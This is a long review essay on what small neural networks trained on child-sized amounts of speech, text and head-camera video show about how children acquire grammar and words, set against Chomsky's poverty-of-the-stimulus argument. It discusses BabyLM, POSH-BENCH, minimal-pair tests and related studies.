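*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, argues that good predictions don't show that a model and the brain share a mechanism. It borrows the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in an entirely different way. In studies of vision, pictures of one kind of object often share colours and textures as well as shapes, so a network that relies on texture may predict the responses of a brain that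 relies on shape. The paper calls for experiments that separate texture from shape, for example by comparing photographs with line drawings.

Their evidence is about vision, but the objection also applies to language. In almost every sentence of a podcast, a rule based on word order and one based on phrases give the same result. A brain that used phrases and a network that used word order could therefore have closely matching activity for half an hour. To tell them apart, researchers would need to record responses to sentences where the rules disagree. Goldstein and colleagues did test the specific hypothesis that listeners predict words before hearing them, and the recordings support it. But Chomsky could accept that people predict words, because knowing a grammar would help them do so.

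In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) argue against judging this whole line of work by the failures of particular networks. Researchers can change a network's wiring, training data or objective, see which version best matches people, and use the result to form new hypotheses. This is a reasonable defence of using networks to study the brain, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that brains and today's networks learn grammar in the same way.

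### Mathematics, six years later

Hasson and colleagues (2020) listed people's development of "mathematical and logical systems" among the capacities that "seem out of reach" for direct-fit models. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had accepted it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had announced a solution, also written in Lean, to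 another famous problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

So systems built on large neural networks could do mathematics. One reading is that fitting can achieve more than even its advocates expected. Each step of a proof may resemble steps in the proofs the network was trained on, and a long enough series of familiar steps can lead to a new result. Hasson and colleagues allowed for this, since they expected deliberate reasoning to grow out of direct fit.

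The other reading is that these networks do more than interpolate, because training has given them general methods that work far beyond their examples. Hasson and colleagues said direct-fit models lacked such methods. Familiar steps can be combined in an enormous number of ways, almost all of them useless, and closeness to old proofs doesn't obviously explain how a system finds a combination that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859.

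The proof alone doesn't show which reading is right, just as a list of grammatical sentences doesn't show the procedure a speaker used to build them. Lean checks what the system wrote, not how it came to write it. The word "interpolation" is also too vague to answer the question. By Balestriero and colleagues' definition, almost everything a large network does is extrapolation, but if interpolation only means closeness in some space the network has learned, even a new proof might count as interpolation. The second reading does look stronger for mathematics, because nobody has identified a space in which this proof was close to earlier ones.

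We can infer little about how children learn grammar from either reading. Developers train systems like Claude on trillions of words and also by rewarding correct answers. When a system works in Lean, Lean immediately flags an invalid step, and the system can try another. The system can get this direct negative evidence reliably and as often as needed, whereas children get hardly any.

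## What networks learn about grammar from a child's amount of text

The AI systems that write proofs have trained on trillions of words. Researchers have also trained small networks on 10 to 100 million words, which is roughly the range from what a child has heard by the start of school to what they have heard by early adolescence. In some of these experiments, the researchers first removed the sentences that show which of two grammatical rules is correct.

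### Comparing pairs of sentences

A small language model can't answer questions about grammar, so researchers look at the probabilities it gives to sentences. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. Long sentences and rare words lower this probability even when the grammar is correct, so researchers use minimal pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike", and count how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

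The most widely used collection of sentence pairs, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, which a program generated from templates. Individual people agree with its answers nearly 90 per cent of the time. Most of the sets test everyday grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, rather than the rare constructions that linguists argue about.

A model can also choose the right sentence for the wrong reason. In 2005, the psychologists Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen tested a program that only counted pairs and triples of neighbouring words in speech to children. It nearly always chose questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?" over "Is the man who tall is happy?" Three years later, Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues traced this success mostly to common word pairs such as "who is". The program did much worse on questions where no such pair identified the correct version.

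### Questions and gaps

Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen tested the rule for questions more directly in 2020. They trained networks to turn statements into questions in a small artificial version of English, using only examples where moving the first auxiliary and moving the main one give the same result. They then tested them on statements where the results differ. The behavior of ordinary networks varied with design details that had no obvious connection to grammar. Only networks built to process a sentence as nested phrases consistently followed its structure.

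In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues did a similar experiment with about 9.6 million words of real speech to children. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the transformer gave the higher probability to the auxiliary from the main clause in 26 per cent of the test questions, and a recurrent network did so in 15 per cent. Both networks' choices usually matched the rule that moves the first auxiliary, which Chomsky said children never consider.

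Since then, several teams have got networks to follow the right rule more often. Some trained them for much longer or used sentences with more varied structure. Yedetore and Najoung Kim had networks learn sentences' meanings as well, and their result supports the idea that children learn from pairs of strings and meanings. But Yang and colleagues point out that most of these successes used artificial data.

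Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy reported better results with questions that leave a gap, like the one after "sell" in "What will Selim sell?" A model that has learned the connection should assign a low probability to a sentence that starts with "what" but has no gap. But "what" should not raise the probability of a gap where English forbids one, as in "his car and ___". Linguists call these places islands. The networks' predictions mostly fit both patterns, including those of a network trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. The researchers concluded that a learner with no built-in knowledge of islands can acquire them from text.

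In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied that these networks had learned only the easy part. "What will Selim wash and sell?" is grammatical because both verbs have a gap where their object would be, whereas "What will Selim wash and sell his car?" is not. Similarly, "Which article did you file without reading?" is grammatical, but "Which article did you file the report without reading?" is not. Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested Yedetore's two networks on thousands of such pairs. For sentences joined by "and", the transformer got 69 per cent right and the recurrent network 21 per cent. For the "without reading" type, the transformer got 31 per cent right and the recurrent network 49 per cent.

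When Lan, Chemla and Katzir added examples of these constructions to one network's training text, its performance improved considerably. They took this as tentative support for Chomsky, because the network could learn the pattern but ordinary text didn't contain enough evidence for it. This is a good argument about that network, but a learner with different biases might have learned more from the original text.

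### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, a group of linguists and computer scientists has run an annual competition, the BabyLM challenge, to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. BabyLM's website explains the limit by noting that the model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

Participants can use their own text or the organisers' corpus. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 100-million-word version has about 28 million words from recordings of children and their carers, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation.

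Small models have become good at BLiMP. GPT-BERT, which won the second round, scored 86 per cent after training on 100 million words. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words from the text on either side. A model with GPT-2's design, which only predicts the next word, scored 66 per cent with 10 million words and 75 per cent with 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some third-round entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

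The improvements have mostly come from new network designs and training objectives. Many participants have tried training on simple sentences before complex ones, as a child might hear them, but this has not helped consistently. In the third round, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT's average over the language tasks. Entries trained on pictures as well as text did no better than the organisers' own models, so the competition has not yet supported Hasson and colleagues' suggestion that input from several senses makes up for a shortage of words. However, few teams have tried training on both, and captioned photographs are a poor imitation of what a child sees.

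The first round also tested inductive bias. Each network learned to sort sentences into two groups from examples that fitted both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Its answers on new sentences showed which rule it used, on a scale from −1 (always superficial) to 1 (always grammatical). The best model scored −0.01 after 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million, and most entries scored below zero. Networks could therefore do well on everyday grammar without strongly favoring grammatical rules over superficial ones.

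The fourth round, in 2026, added Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best scores on minimal pairs as of 6 May: 81 per cent for English, 82 for Dutch and 79 for Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe an entry that ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. They had a large language model summarise and translate the training text, which helped to raise the score 11 points above their baseline. The large language model had learned from far more text than any child hears, so the entry is better evidence about how to prepare data than about what a child's input contains.

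### Four constructions that children learn early

Yang and colleagues built POSH-BENCH, a test of constructions that linguists have used in poverty of the stimulus arguments. Its 4,500 minimal pairs cover questions with a clause inside the subject, islands, "wanna", and words like "herself". They trained networks on collections of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, repeating each run three times with different random starting weights.

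For the three smaller collections, the researchers made a second version without the direct evidence. They used a program to remove questions with a clause attached to the subject, and sentences in which two or more nouns or pronouns came before a "-self" word, and set it to remove too much rather than too little. They then read 1,000 of the remaining questions with two auxiliaries and found none that could be used to decide between the rules. There was no direct evidence to remove for islands or "wanna".

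The table gives the percentage of pairs the transformer got right, alongside the results for GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The children's figures come from earlier experiments.

| Construction | 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 10 million, kept | 100 million, kept | GPT-2 | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 38 at three to four and a half; 80 up to almost six |
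| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 55 to 67 at about three; 78 to 93 at about four |
| "Herself", "himself" | 52.8 | 53.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 58 at four; 89 at six |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 | No figures by age |

The children mostly had to say sentences or act them out, so chance for them was not 50 per cent. The younger children's score of 38 per cent on questions comes from Crain and Nakayama's experiment, where none of the mistakes came from moving the first verb. Those children may have known more about the rule than a network that scores 55 per cent. The children improved quickly with age, while the network did not improve at all on questions.

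#### Questions stay near chance

With the direct evidence left in the text, the transformer scored 55, 53, 54 and 52 per cent on questions as the text grew from 10 to 100 million words. At 100 million words, it did a little better on clauses like "who did read the book" (58 per cent) and no better than guessing on clauses like "who the boy did see" (48 per cent).

Some of this may be due to the test. A typical pair is "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" The first is grammatical, but people seldom use its emphatic "did", which lowers the sentence's probability. The kind of text also changed with the amount, from about three-quarters speech in the smaller collections to only 38 per cent in the largest, which included 22 million words of stories written by AI. Neither problem explains why the other three constructions improved. GPT-2 scored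 79 per cent on the same pairs, so a network of this type can do much better, but it had far more text to learn from.

#### Removing the direct evidence makes no consistent difference

The transformer scored about the same on questions with and without the deciding examples, but both scores were close to guessing. The comparison therefore shows only that the few examples in the text didn't help it, not that it learned the rule without them.

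The results for "herself" are more informative. When trained on 50 million words, the transformer chose the correct sentence in pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The boy said the girl likes himself" 83 per cent of the time with the direct evidence and 80 per cent without it. It learned this almost entirely from sentences like "The girl hurt herself", which have only one noun that "herself" could refer to.

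But those sentences fit more than one rule. A learner could conclude that "herself" refers to the subject of its own clause, which is correct, or to the nearest noun. In "The girl said that the man who saw the woman likes himself", the nearest noun is "woman", so the second rule wrongly gives "herself". The nearest noun gives the wrong answer in about half of the templates in Yang and colleagues' harder set and the right answer in the rest, so a learner using that rule would score about 50 per cent. The transformer scored 50 per cent on the harder set after 50 million words without direct evidence. After 100 million words with direct evidence, it scored 55 per cent on the harder set and 91 per cent on the easier one. Even GPT-2 scored only 59 per cent on the harder set, against 96 per cent on the easier one.

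These scores are what you would expect if the networks used the nearest noun, though they don't prove it. That would mean they learned a rule about word order from data that also fitted a rule about structure.

The largest difference was for "wanna", where the transformer did better, not worse, after the researchers removed sentences. None of the removals targeted "wanna". Yang and colleagues suggest that removing other questions made those with "wanna" more prominent, but the program removed only about 0.3 per cent of sentences. Chance variation seems a more likely explanation, since scores differed widely among the three runs that used 10 million words and kept the evidence.

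#### A five-word model does nearly as well

Yang and colleagues also tested a much simpler program, which predicts each word from the four before it by counting sequences in the training text. Its prediction of "leave" in "Will the man who did read the book leave?" can depend on "did read the book" but not on "Will", so it cannot identify which auxiliary moved. The next table compares it with the transformer after training on 10 million words without direct evidence.

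| Type of pair (grammatical example) | Five-word model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the man who did read the book leave? | 61.6 | 61.5 |
| Will the man who the boy did see leave? | 60.2 | 54.0 |
| Can the man the boy did see explain? | 60.4 | 51.5 |
| When do you wanna laugh? | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| What did the girl see that he likes? | 76.8 | 93.7 |
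| What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | 25.6 | 37.4 |
| The boy said the girl likes herself. | 40.4 | 61.0 |
| The boy said the girl's dad likes himself. | 50.2 | 44.6 |

The five-word model matched or beat the transformer on all three kinds of question and nearly matched it on "wanna". An above-chance score on these pairs therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about structure. The transformer had a clearer advantage on some islands and on the easier "herself" pairs, although the nearest noun may explain its advantage on the "herself" pairs.

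The five-word model's scores were also unstable. After training on 50 million words that included the direct evidence, it answered correctly on every pair like "What did the girl see that he likes?" but on only 6 per cent of the pairs with "wanna". Without the direct evidence, it got 75 per cent of each kind right. Hundreds of pairs come from the same few templates, so a small change in the frequency of one word sequence can alter most of the answers.

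The "wanna" pairs are a particularly weak test. They compare "When do you wanna laugh?" with "Who do you wanna laugh?" They don't use "Who do you want to laugh?" as the comparison because "want to" is so much more common than "wanna" that it would nearly always score higher. A model could pass just by giving "who" and "laugh" a low probability together, without having learned when "want to" can contract. So the transformer's 92 per cent does not show that it learned the restriction from the absence of "wanna" in such questions. GPT-2's 44 per cent doesn't show much about grammar either, since "wanna" rarely appears in written text.

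The evidence for islands is better, but Yang and colleagues cite a stricter test in which networks trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the three types of island. Their experiment establishes that some preferences for grammatical sentences emerge from very little text, without direct examples, but not that those preferences come from the rules children learn.

### Building in a preference

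If networks learn less from their data than children do, they may lack the right biases. Yang and colleagues added three biases to a small transformer and trained it on the 10 million words that contained no direct evidence.

For the first, the network was trained on strings of brackets before any English. The brackets come in several types, and each opening bracket must be closed later. This gives the network practice at connecting items that are far apart but teaches it nothing about nouns or verbs.

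The second is much stronger. A parsing program, already trained on English sentences that people had labelled by hand, worked out the grammatical structure of every sentence in the network's training text, and the network learned to give more weight to words that were close together in that structure. If this method worked, it would show that such guidance helps, but a supporter of the general learner would still need to explain where a child gets that guidance.

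The third imitates a small child's limited memory by making distant words count for less. The network multiplies a word's weight by e to the power of −d × 0.6ᵗ, where d is how many words back the word is and t is the number of the current pass through the text. On the first pass, this divides the weight of a word ten places back by about 400. By the tenth pass, it reduces that weight by only 6 per cent. The idea comes from the psychologist Elissa Newport, who suggested that children learn grammar well partly because they cannot take in long stretches of speech at once.

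The second and third preferences improved the network's scores on BLiMP and two similar collections, but the gains on POSH-BENCH were much smaller and less consistent. Guidance from sentence structure helped with questions and "herself", and bracket training combined with the memory limit helped with islands, but no method helped with every construction tested.

In 2025, Thomas McCoy and the psychologist Thomas Griffiths gave a network a bias more systematically. Their Bayesian prior built languages out of simple operations, such as repeating a pattern or nesting one inside another, and favoured languages that needed few of them. They sampled many small artificial languages from this prior and had the network learn them one at a time. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next from fewer examples. Lake and Baroni had used much the same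 method to train a network to combine words.

The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples, almost as well as a Bayesian learner and far faster. McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on millions of words of speech to children. It predicted that speech only slightly better than a network with ordinary starting weights, and did only slightly better on minimal pairs. The method still makes a learner like the one Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier described more practical, because it needs neither a list of grammars nor a slow search through them. It is debatable whether the bias in the network's starting weights is domain-general, since nesting and repetition occur outside language but McCoy and Griffiths chose them with language in mind.

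### Objections to the method

Bazin and colleagues reviewed this research and found several assumptions that researchers seldom defend. One is that a network can go through its training text many times. A child hears a sentence once, while a BabyLM entry may be trained on the same 100 million words ten times. Yang and colleagues allowed about 100 passes through their smallest collection, although they stopped training when predictions no longer improved.

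The organisers of the second BabyLM round set no limit on passes through the training text, arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from those memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this. After that round showed that more passes gave better scores, the organisers limited teams to about ten. Charpentier and colleagues explain that memories might have some effect after the first hearing, but that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child. The organisers also wanted to stop teams with more computing power from having too great an advantage.

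Training a network on the same text repeatedly makes it harder to say that the network learns as efficiently as a child. But repetition adds no new sentences that could decide between two rules. If a network learned the right rule after ten passes, the text and the network's biases together would still have been enough to learn it.

Bazin and colleagues also object that nobody agrees on what a realistic collection of text contains. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) counts only 39 per cent of the first BabyLM corpus as plausible input for a child. GPT-BERT won the second BabyLM round with training text that was two-thirds educational web pages and AI-written textbooks and about 10 per cent speech to children. The winner of the third round's 10-million-word track used no speech to children.

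Whether networks train on speech to children or on other text makes less difference than one might expect. Francesca Padovani and colleagues trained two identical networks on 4.3 million words, one on speech to children and the other on Wikipedia, and both scored 61 per cent on BLiMP. Binyamin (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, found that speech to children helped with grammar when networks learned a single language. Yang and colleagues also say that child-like text worked better than Wikipedia, including for questions, but their transformer scored higher on questions with 100 million words of Wikipedia (60 per cent) than with the child-like text (52 per cent). Much of the child-like text's overall advantage came from the results for "wanna".

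Bazin and colleagues infer from this that networks and children learn differently, because a realistic model of a child should do better with realistic input. These results alone don't establish that, since any ordinary text might contain the same evidence about common constructions. They are more justified in saying that it is unclear whether researchers train these networks in conditions like those in which children learn.

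Bazin and colleagues also point out that ranking the two sentences in a minimal pair is easier than judging a sentence on its own, which people can do. They accept the method for the sake of argument, and use 90 per cent as a rough standard for human performance on BLiMP. No network they reviewed had reached that standard with 100 million words or fewer, and the scores were lowest on the constructions that matter most for Chomsky's argument. The researchers conclude that these networks have not refuted the argument. They add that the failures don't show that a learner needs innate knowledge of language, because a different network might succeed with the same text.

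## What networks learn from recordings of children's lives

The networks in the last section learned from text, where words are already separated and consistently spelled. A child hears a continuous stream of sound and usually sees something at the same time. Hasson and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this kind of input is far richer than text. Researchers can now test the idea by training networks on recordings from children's homes and from cameras worn on children's heads.

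### One family's speech, day by day

Hasson's own laboratory has made the most ambitious attempt. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, used recordings from eight of the fifteen homes in the First 1,000 Days project. The speech near each child came to between 6 and 27 million words, and they trained a separate network on each child's share. They call this network a learning agent. It starts with random weights and has three parts:

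1. The encoder turns sound into labels. It divides speech into slices of 20 milliseconds and gives each slice one of 512 labels, whose meaning nobody specifies. Training hides 80 per cent of the input, and the encoder has to work out the labels of the hidden slices from the rest.
2. The decoder merges repeated labels and predicts the next one from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.
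3. The dictionary stores stretches of sound, such as words, that the decoder has come to predict reliably.

The agent receives the family's speech in its original order. Each day's training contains two hours of speech in the early months and eight hours from 14 months on. At the end of each day, the agent trains again on speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the way sleeping brains replay memories. Every week they test the agent on the following week's speech, which it has not yet trained on.

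The most detailed account is of one child, called Coral. After 24 months of training, her agent had labels specific to 38 of the 39 English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. It lacked one only for the rare sound in the middle of "measure". The agent had also learned nearly all of 649 words from a standard checklist parents use to report children's vocabulary. The other seven agents learned between 36 and 38 phonemes. On average, the eight agents reached vocabulary milestones within about 22 days of the age at which the children did.

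### How much speech the agent needed

Raviv and colleagues also trained Coral's agent on part of each day's speech. The second column below gives each share in words per year, at the rate the agent received from 14 months.

| Share of each day's speech | Approximate words a year | Checklist words learned by 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | None |
| 30% | 3 million | 80 of 649 |
| 70% | 7 million | About 90% of the full-data result |
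| 100% | 10 million | Nearly all |

They conclude that only very dense recordings are enough. This fits the 2020 paper's emphasis on dense sampling, but needing so much speech makes the agent look less like a child. The average child in Gilkerson's study was within earshot of about 4.5 million words of adult speech a year, less than half of what Coral's agent received. When given only half of its speech, the agent acquired 19 per cent of the total vocabulary it acquired with all of it. At the bottom of Frank's range, a child hears about 1.2 million words a year, close to the amount from which the agent learned no checklist words. Such children still learn to talk, so they must have something the agent lacks, which could be sight, other people's attention, an innate bias or a better way of learning.

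The agent also needed roughly 25 to 30 passes through each day's speech to learn words. A single pass was not enough, and it still struggled with five.

The agent's failure with 10 per cent of the speech, shown in the table, may be due to too little training rather than too little information in the speech. The number of times the agent adjusts its weights depends on the hours of speech multiplied by the number of exposures and the number of updates an hour. If the other settings stayed the same, cutting the speech to a tenth also cut the updates to a tenth, and the encoder needs about 100,000 updates before its labels stabilise. Replaying the smaller sample ten times as often would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

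### What the researchers built in

The match between the agents' vocabulary curves and the children's is less impressive than it looks, because Raviv and colleagues used each child's curve to set up that child's agent. They chose the number of updates an hour so that the encoder would settle at about the age when the child understood 50 words. They also held the decoder back at first, then let it learn faster along an S-shaped schedule timed by the age at which the child knew half the checklist. They tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 exposures a day and kept the number that gave the best match.

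The children reached half the checklist at 12 to 22 months. The agents did so at similar ages, largely because of the three settings the researchers chose. The steepness of the curves, which the researchers set less directly, matched only in part. The order in which agents and children learned nouns is better evidence. The two orders agreed well, and none of the three settings could have made an agent learn "ball" before "lamp". But both may learn common words first, whatever the method of learning.

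Some of the children's data is also extrapolated. The parents' reports of which words their children understood end at 16 months, and Raviv and colleagues extended the children's curves from there. Coral's parents reported that she understood 97 words at 12 months, but the figure of 632 words at 24 months is a projection. Raviv and colleagues also had to extend the agent's curve for three children with less recorded speech.

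The curves also measure different things. A parent ticks "ball" if the child understands it. The agent gets credit for "ball" once the decoder has confidently predicted at least 90 per cent of the word's sound on 15 occasions. The agent has not learned that balls are round, or that the word refers to anything. The scoring program also used the transcript to mark where each word began, so the results don't show that the agent could find where words begin by itself.

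The recordings of the families had too much noise and echo, so Raviv and colleagues gave the agent synthesised speech instead. The synthesiser read the transcripts in eight clear female voices, including one modelled on the child's mother. This made the sounds easier to learn but removed the natural intonation that might have helped to mark words and phrases. Transcripts of recordings like these often contain errors, and the synthesiser read those too.

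Raviv and colleagues acknowledge that clean speech simplifies the problem and that the agent lacks sight and social contact, and they leave syntax for future work. Yet they write in the abstract that everyday environments provide "sufficient structure for language acquisition". They conclude more cautiously that units resembling phonemes and words can emerge through direct fit to a child's environment. The results support that conclusion, at least for cleaned-up speech, which is a real achievement for a network that starts without any words or phonemes. But Chomsky's argument was about grammar, and a child could learn from Coral's 10 million words a year that "is" is a word and still not know which "is" to move in a question.

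### Sam's head camera

Coral's agent learned the sounds of words without their meanings. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a network what words refer to. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore occasionally between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking hours and yielded 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

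One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they did not. Nobody labels the objects in the frames. To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from Sam's recordings and checked which frame it matched to the word.

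The network chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time for 22 words, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a network of the same general type trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched their frames, the score fell to 26.7 per cent. The network had therefore learned from words and objects occurring together.

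The network did much worse with photographs of unfamiliar objects on a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent over 64 words. Its errors included associating "hand" with sand, because people mostly said "hand" when Sam was playing with sand.

Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* quotes a statement by Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, that "we can get more with just learning than commonly thought". That is fair for the names of common objects. Anna Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, called learning by association a solid start but said it may not be enough for a child to learn a word fully. Vong and colleagues don't rule out stronger biases or social cues, and argue only that a learner can make progress without them.

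The result has no direct bearing on grammar. The network averages the numbers for the words in an utterance and ignores their order, so it represents "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" identically. A version that processed the words in order scored slightly lower, at 58.9 per cent. The test used single words, so the lower score doesn't show that word order is useless.

Relying on one child, Sam, was another weakness of the original study. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from Sam and two other children. They trained separate networks for each child and tested them on 41 words. The best networks for the three children scored 51, 43 and 49 per cent, so the original finding was not unique to Sam. They suspect that the recordings behind the lowest score were less useful because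 that child's parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show.

Training the network on about 3.5 times as much of Sam's video raised its score on the original 22 words only from 57 to 63 per cent. The small gain is probably due in part to the test, since some of its frames were ambiguous even for CLIP.

### More video, and the few useful moments in it

BabyView is a newer collection of head-camera recordings, which The BabyView Project describes as the largest open video dataset of children's everyday experience. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of it, from 48 children in mainly English-speaking settings. That is about seven months of one child's waking life, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year.

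Researchers tested whether networks like Vong's have more trouble learning words or learning to see by keeping the word-learning part the same and changing the part that processes images. With a vision network trained on 1.7 billion images from the internet, the system matched words to photographs of 60 common objects with 81.6 per cent accuracy. It did far worse, though still better than guessing, with vision networks trained only on BabyView. Yet even those vision networks could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly. The difficulty seems to lie in linking words to objects in the cluttered scenes that children see.

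This is some evidence against the claim that children's visual input is rich enough to fit directly. Hasson and colleagues pointed to the thousands of views a child gets of everyday objects, but today's networks can't make good use of several million frames of such views. The claim may still be true, because a child sees far more than BabyView contains and chooses where to look. Frank and colleagues think children could learn good visual representations from experience or partly inherit them through evolution, but their results don't show which is right.

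Frank and colleagues also measured how often people talk about what the child can see. An AI system judged that the utterance referred to something visible in only about 10 per cent of the pairs of frames and utterances, and a check against human judgments suggests a true figure of about 16 per cent. When they trained the network on just the pairs the system had picked out, its accuracy was 88.8 per cent, higher than with the whole collection. Without those pairs, its accuracy fell sharply. Most of the recorded talk therefore contributed little to learning these nouns. The number of hours recorded was a poor guide to how much evidence they contained, just as the number of sentences a child hears is a poor guide to how many of them favour one grammar over another.

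The networks' progress also differed from children's. They began to learn from small amounts of data and improved steadily, while children recognise few of these words at their first birthday and then learn them very quickly. Frank and colleagues caution that their curves show the effect of more data, not development over time, because the networks train repeatedly on the same shuffled data. Coral's agent did reproduce children's slow start and later acceleration, but it had a schedule that held back its decoder. This pattern may therefore depend more on how a learner changes with age than on its input.

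### Whether pictures help with grammar

Sight could help with grammar indirectly, through the clues it gives to what sentences mean. So far, networks have given this idea little support.

Language models can learn some grammar from the words in BabyView alone. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small language models on transcripts from 20 of the families, totalling about 2.8 million words and parts of words. The models chose the grammatical sentence in 63 to 67 per cent of minimal pairs, where guessing would give 50. Models trained on the much shorter transcripts of a single family averaged 55 to 58 per cent. Their scores differed by several points even when the families had similar amounts of speech, so quantity was not the only factor.

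Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, also gave networks the video. They trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of BabyView and no outside data, then tested them on matching sentences to pictures for eight grammatical constructions. The networks scored 54 and 50 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The same designs scored 64 per cent after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. Unlike captions, speech at home usually doesn't describe what is in view.

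Lin and colleagues also gave the networks text-only grammar tests before and after training them to connect words with images. One network used the design of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and the other used the design of GPT-2.

| Training material | Design | Words only (% correct) | After adding images (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | BERT | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| BabyView | GPT-2 | 61.7 | 55.9 |
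| Captioned photographs | BERT | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| Captioned photographs | GPT-2 | 58.4 | 55.8 |

The GPT-2 network's decline in grammar may have more to do with the training method than with the images. A network that moves to a new task often overwrites what it learned from the old one. The BERT network kept training on text while it learned from images, and its grammar hardly got worse, but it didn't improve either, even when the captions matched the photographs well.

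Since its second round, the BabyLM competition has had a track for networks that learn from both pictures and text. The organisers supplied 50 million words of plain text and another 50 million words paired with images. The entries did no better than the organisers' own models. Those models also learned from pictures, so this result doesn't show whether pictures help. To find out, researchers have to train the same network with and without them.

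Theodor Amariucai and Alex Warstadt trained a network on text and images from Wikipedia for the first round, in 2023. They varied the amount of each and included text-only training to prevent forgetting. Adding images neither harmed the network's language nor consistently improved it. They could do only a few training runs, and they noted that images might show a benefit with a better method.

In 2019, Haoyue Shi and colleagues trained a network to group the words of a caption into phrases, rewarding groupings that helped match the caption to its photograph. It recovered phrases better than comparable methods that used only text. A year later, Noriyuki Kojima and colleagues found that much simpler versions did just as well, and that the network relied mainly on which nouns name visible things. Knowing that "cat" names a visible thing helps to identify "a cat" as a phrase. It helps much less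 in learning that "Is the man who is tall happy?" is grammatical and "Is the man who tall is happy?" is not, because a photograph of a tall, happy man fits both equally well.

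## What a network's success or failure shows about children

No network trained on only as much speech as one child hears has yet clearly learned to form questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?" correctly, however long the subject is. If one did, people might conclude that a learner can acquire the rule for forming these questions without knowledge specific to language, that children acquire it that way, or that universal grammar does not exist. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence.

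### What would support each conclusion

A single network could show that such learning is possible if it had no more speech than a child hears, its designers built in nothing about grammar, and the tests ruled out shortcuts such as common word pairs. At least for questions, this would refute the fifth step of Chomsky's argument, that general-purpose learning would not lead children to the right rule. Yang and colleagues say their results challenge the claim that innate syntax is the only route to such rules. That is the right kind of conclusion to draw from networks, but their evidence for it is weak because a program that looked at only five words at a time did nearly as well on many of their tests.

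To show that children learn this way, researchers also need evidence from children. Dolphins find prey by echolocation and sharks by sensing electric fields, so a correct account of how sharks hunt would be wrong about dolphins. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss this example in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* and add that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying sharks. Researchers would have to find that networks and children are alike in ways that rival theories don't predict. For example, the blind children in Landau and Gleitman's study were slow to learn auxiliaries. If a network trained on what those children heard from their mothers were equally slow, that would be some evidence that it and the children learn auxiliaries from the same sentences.

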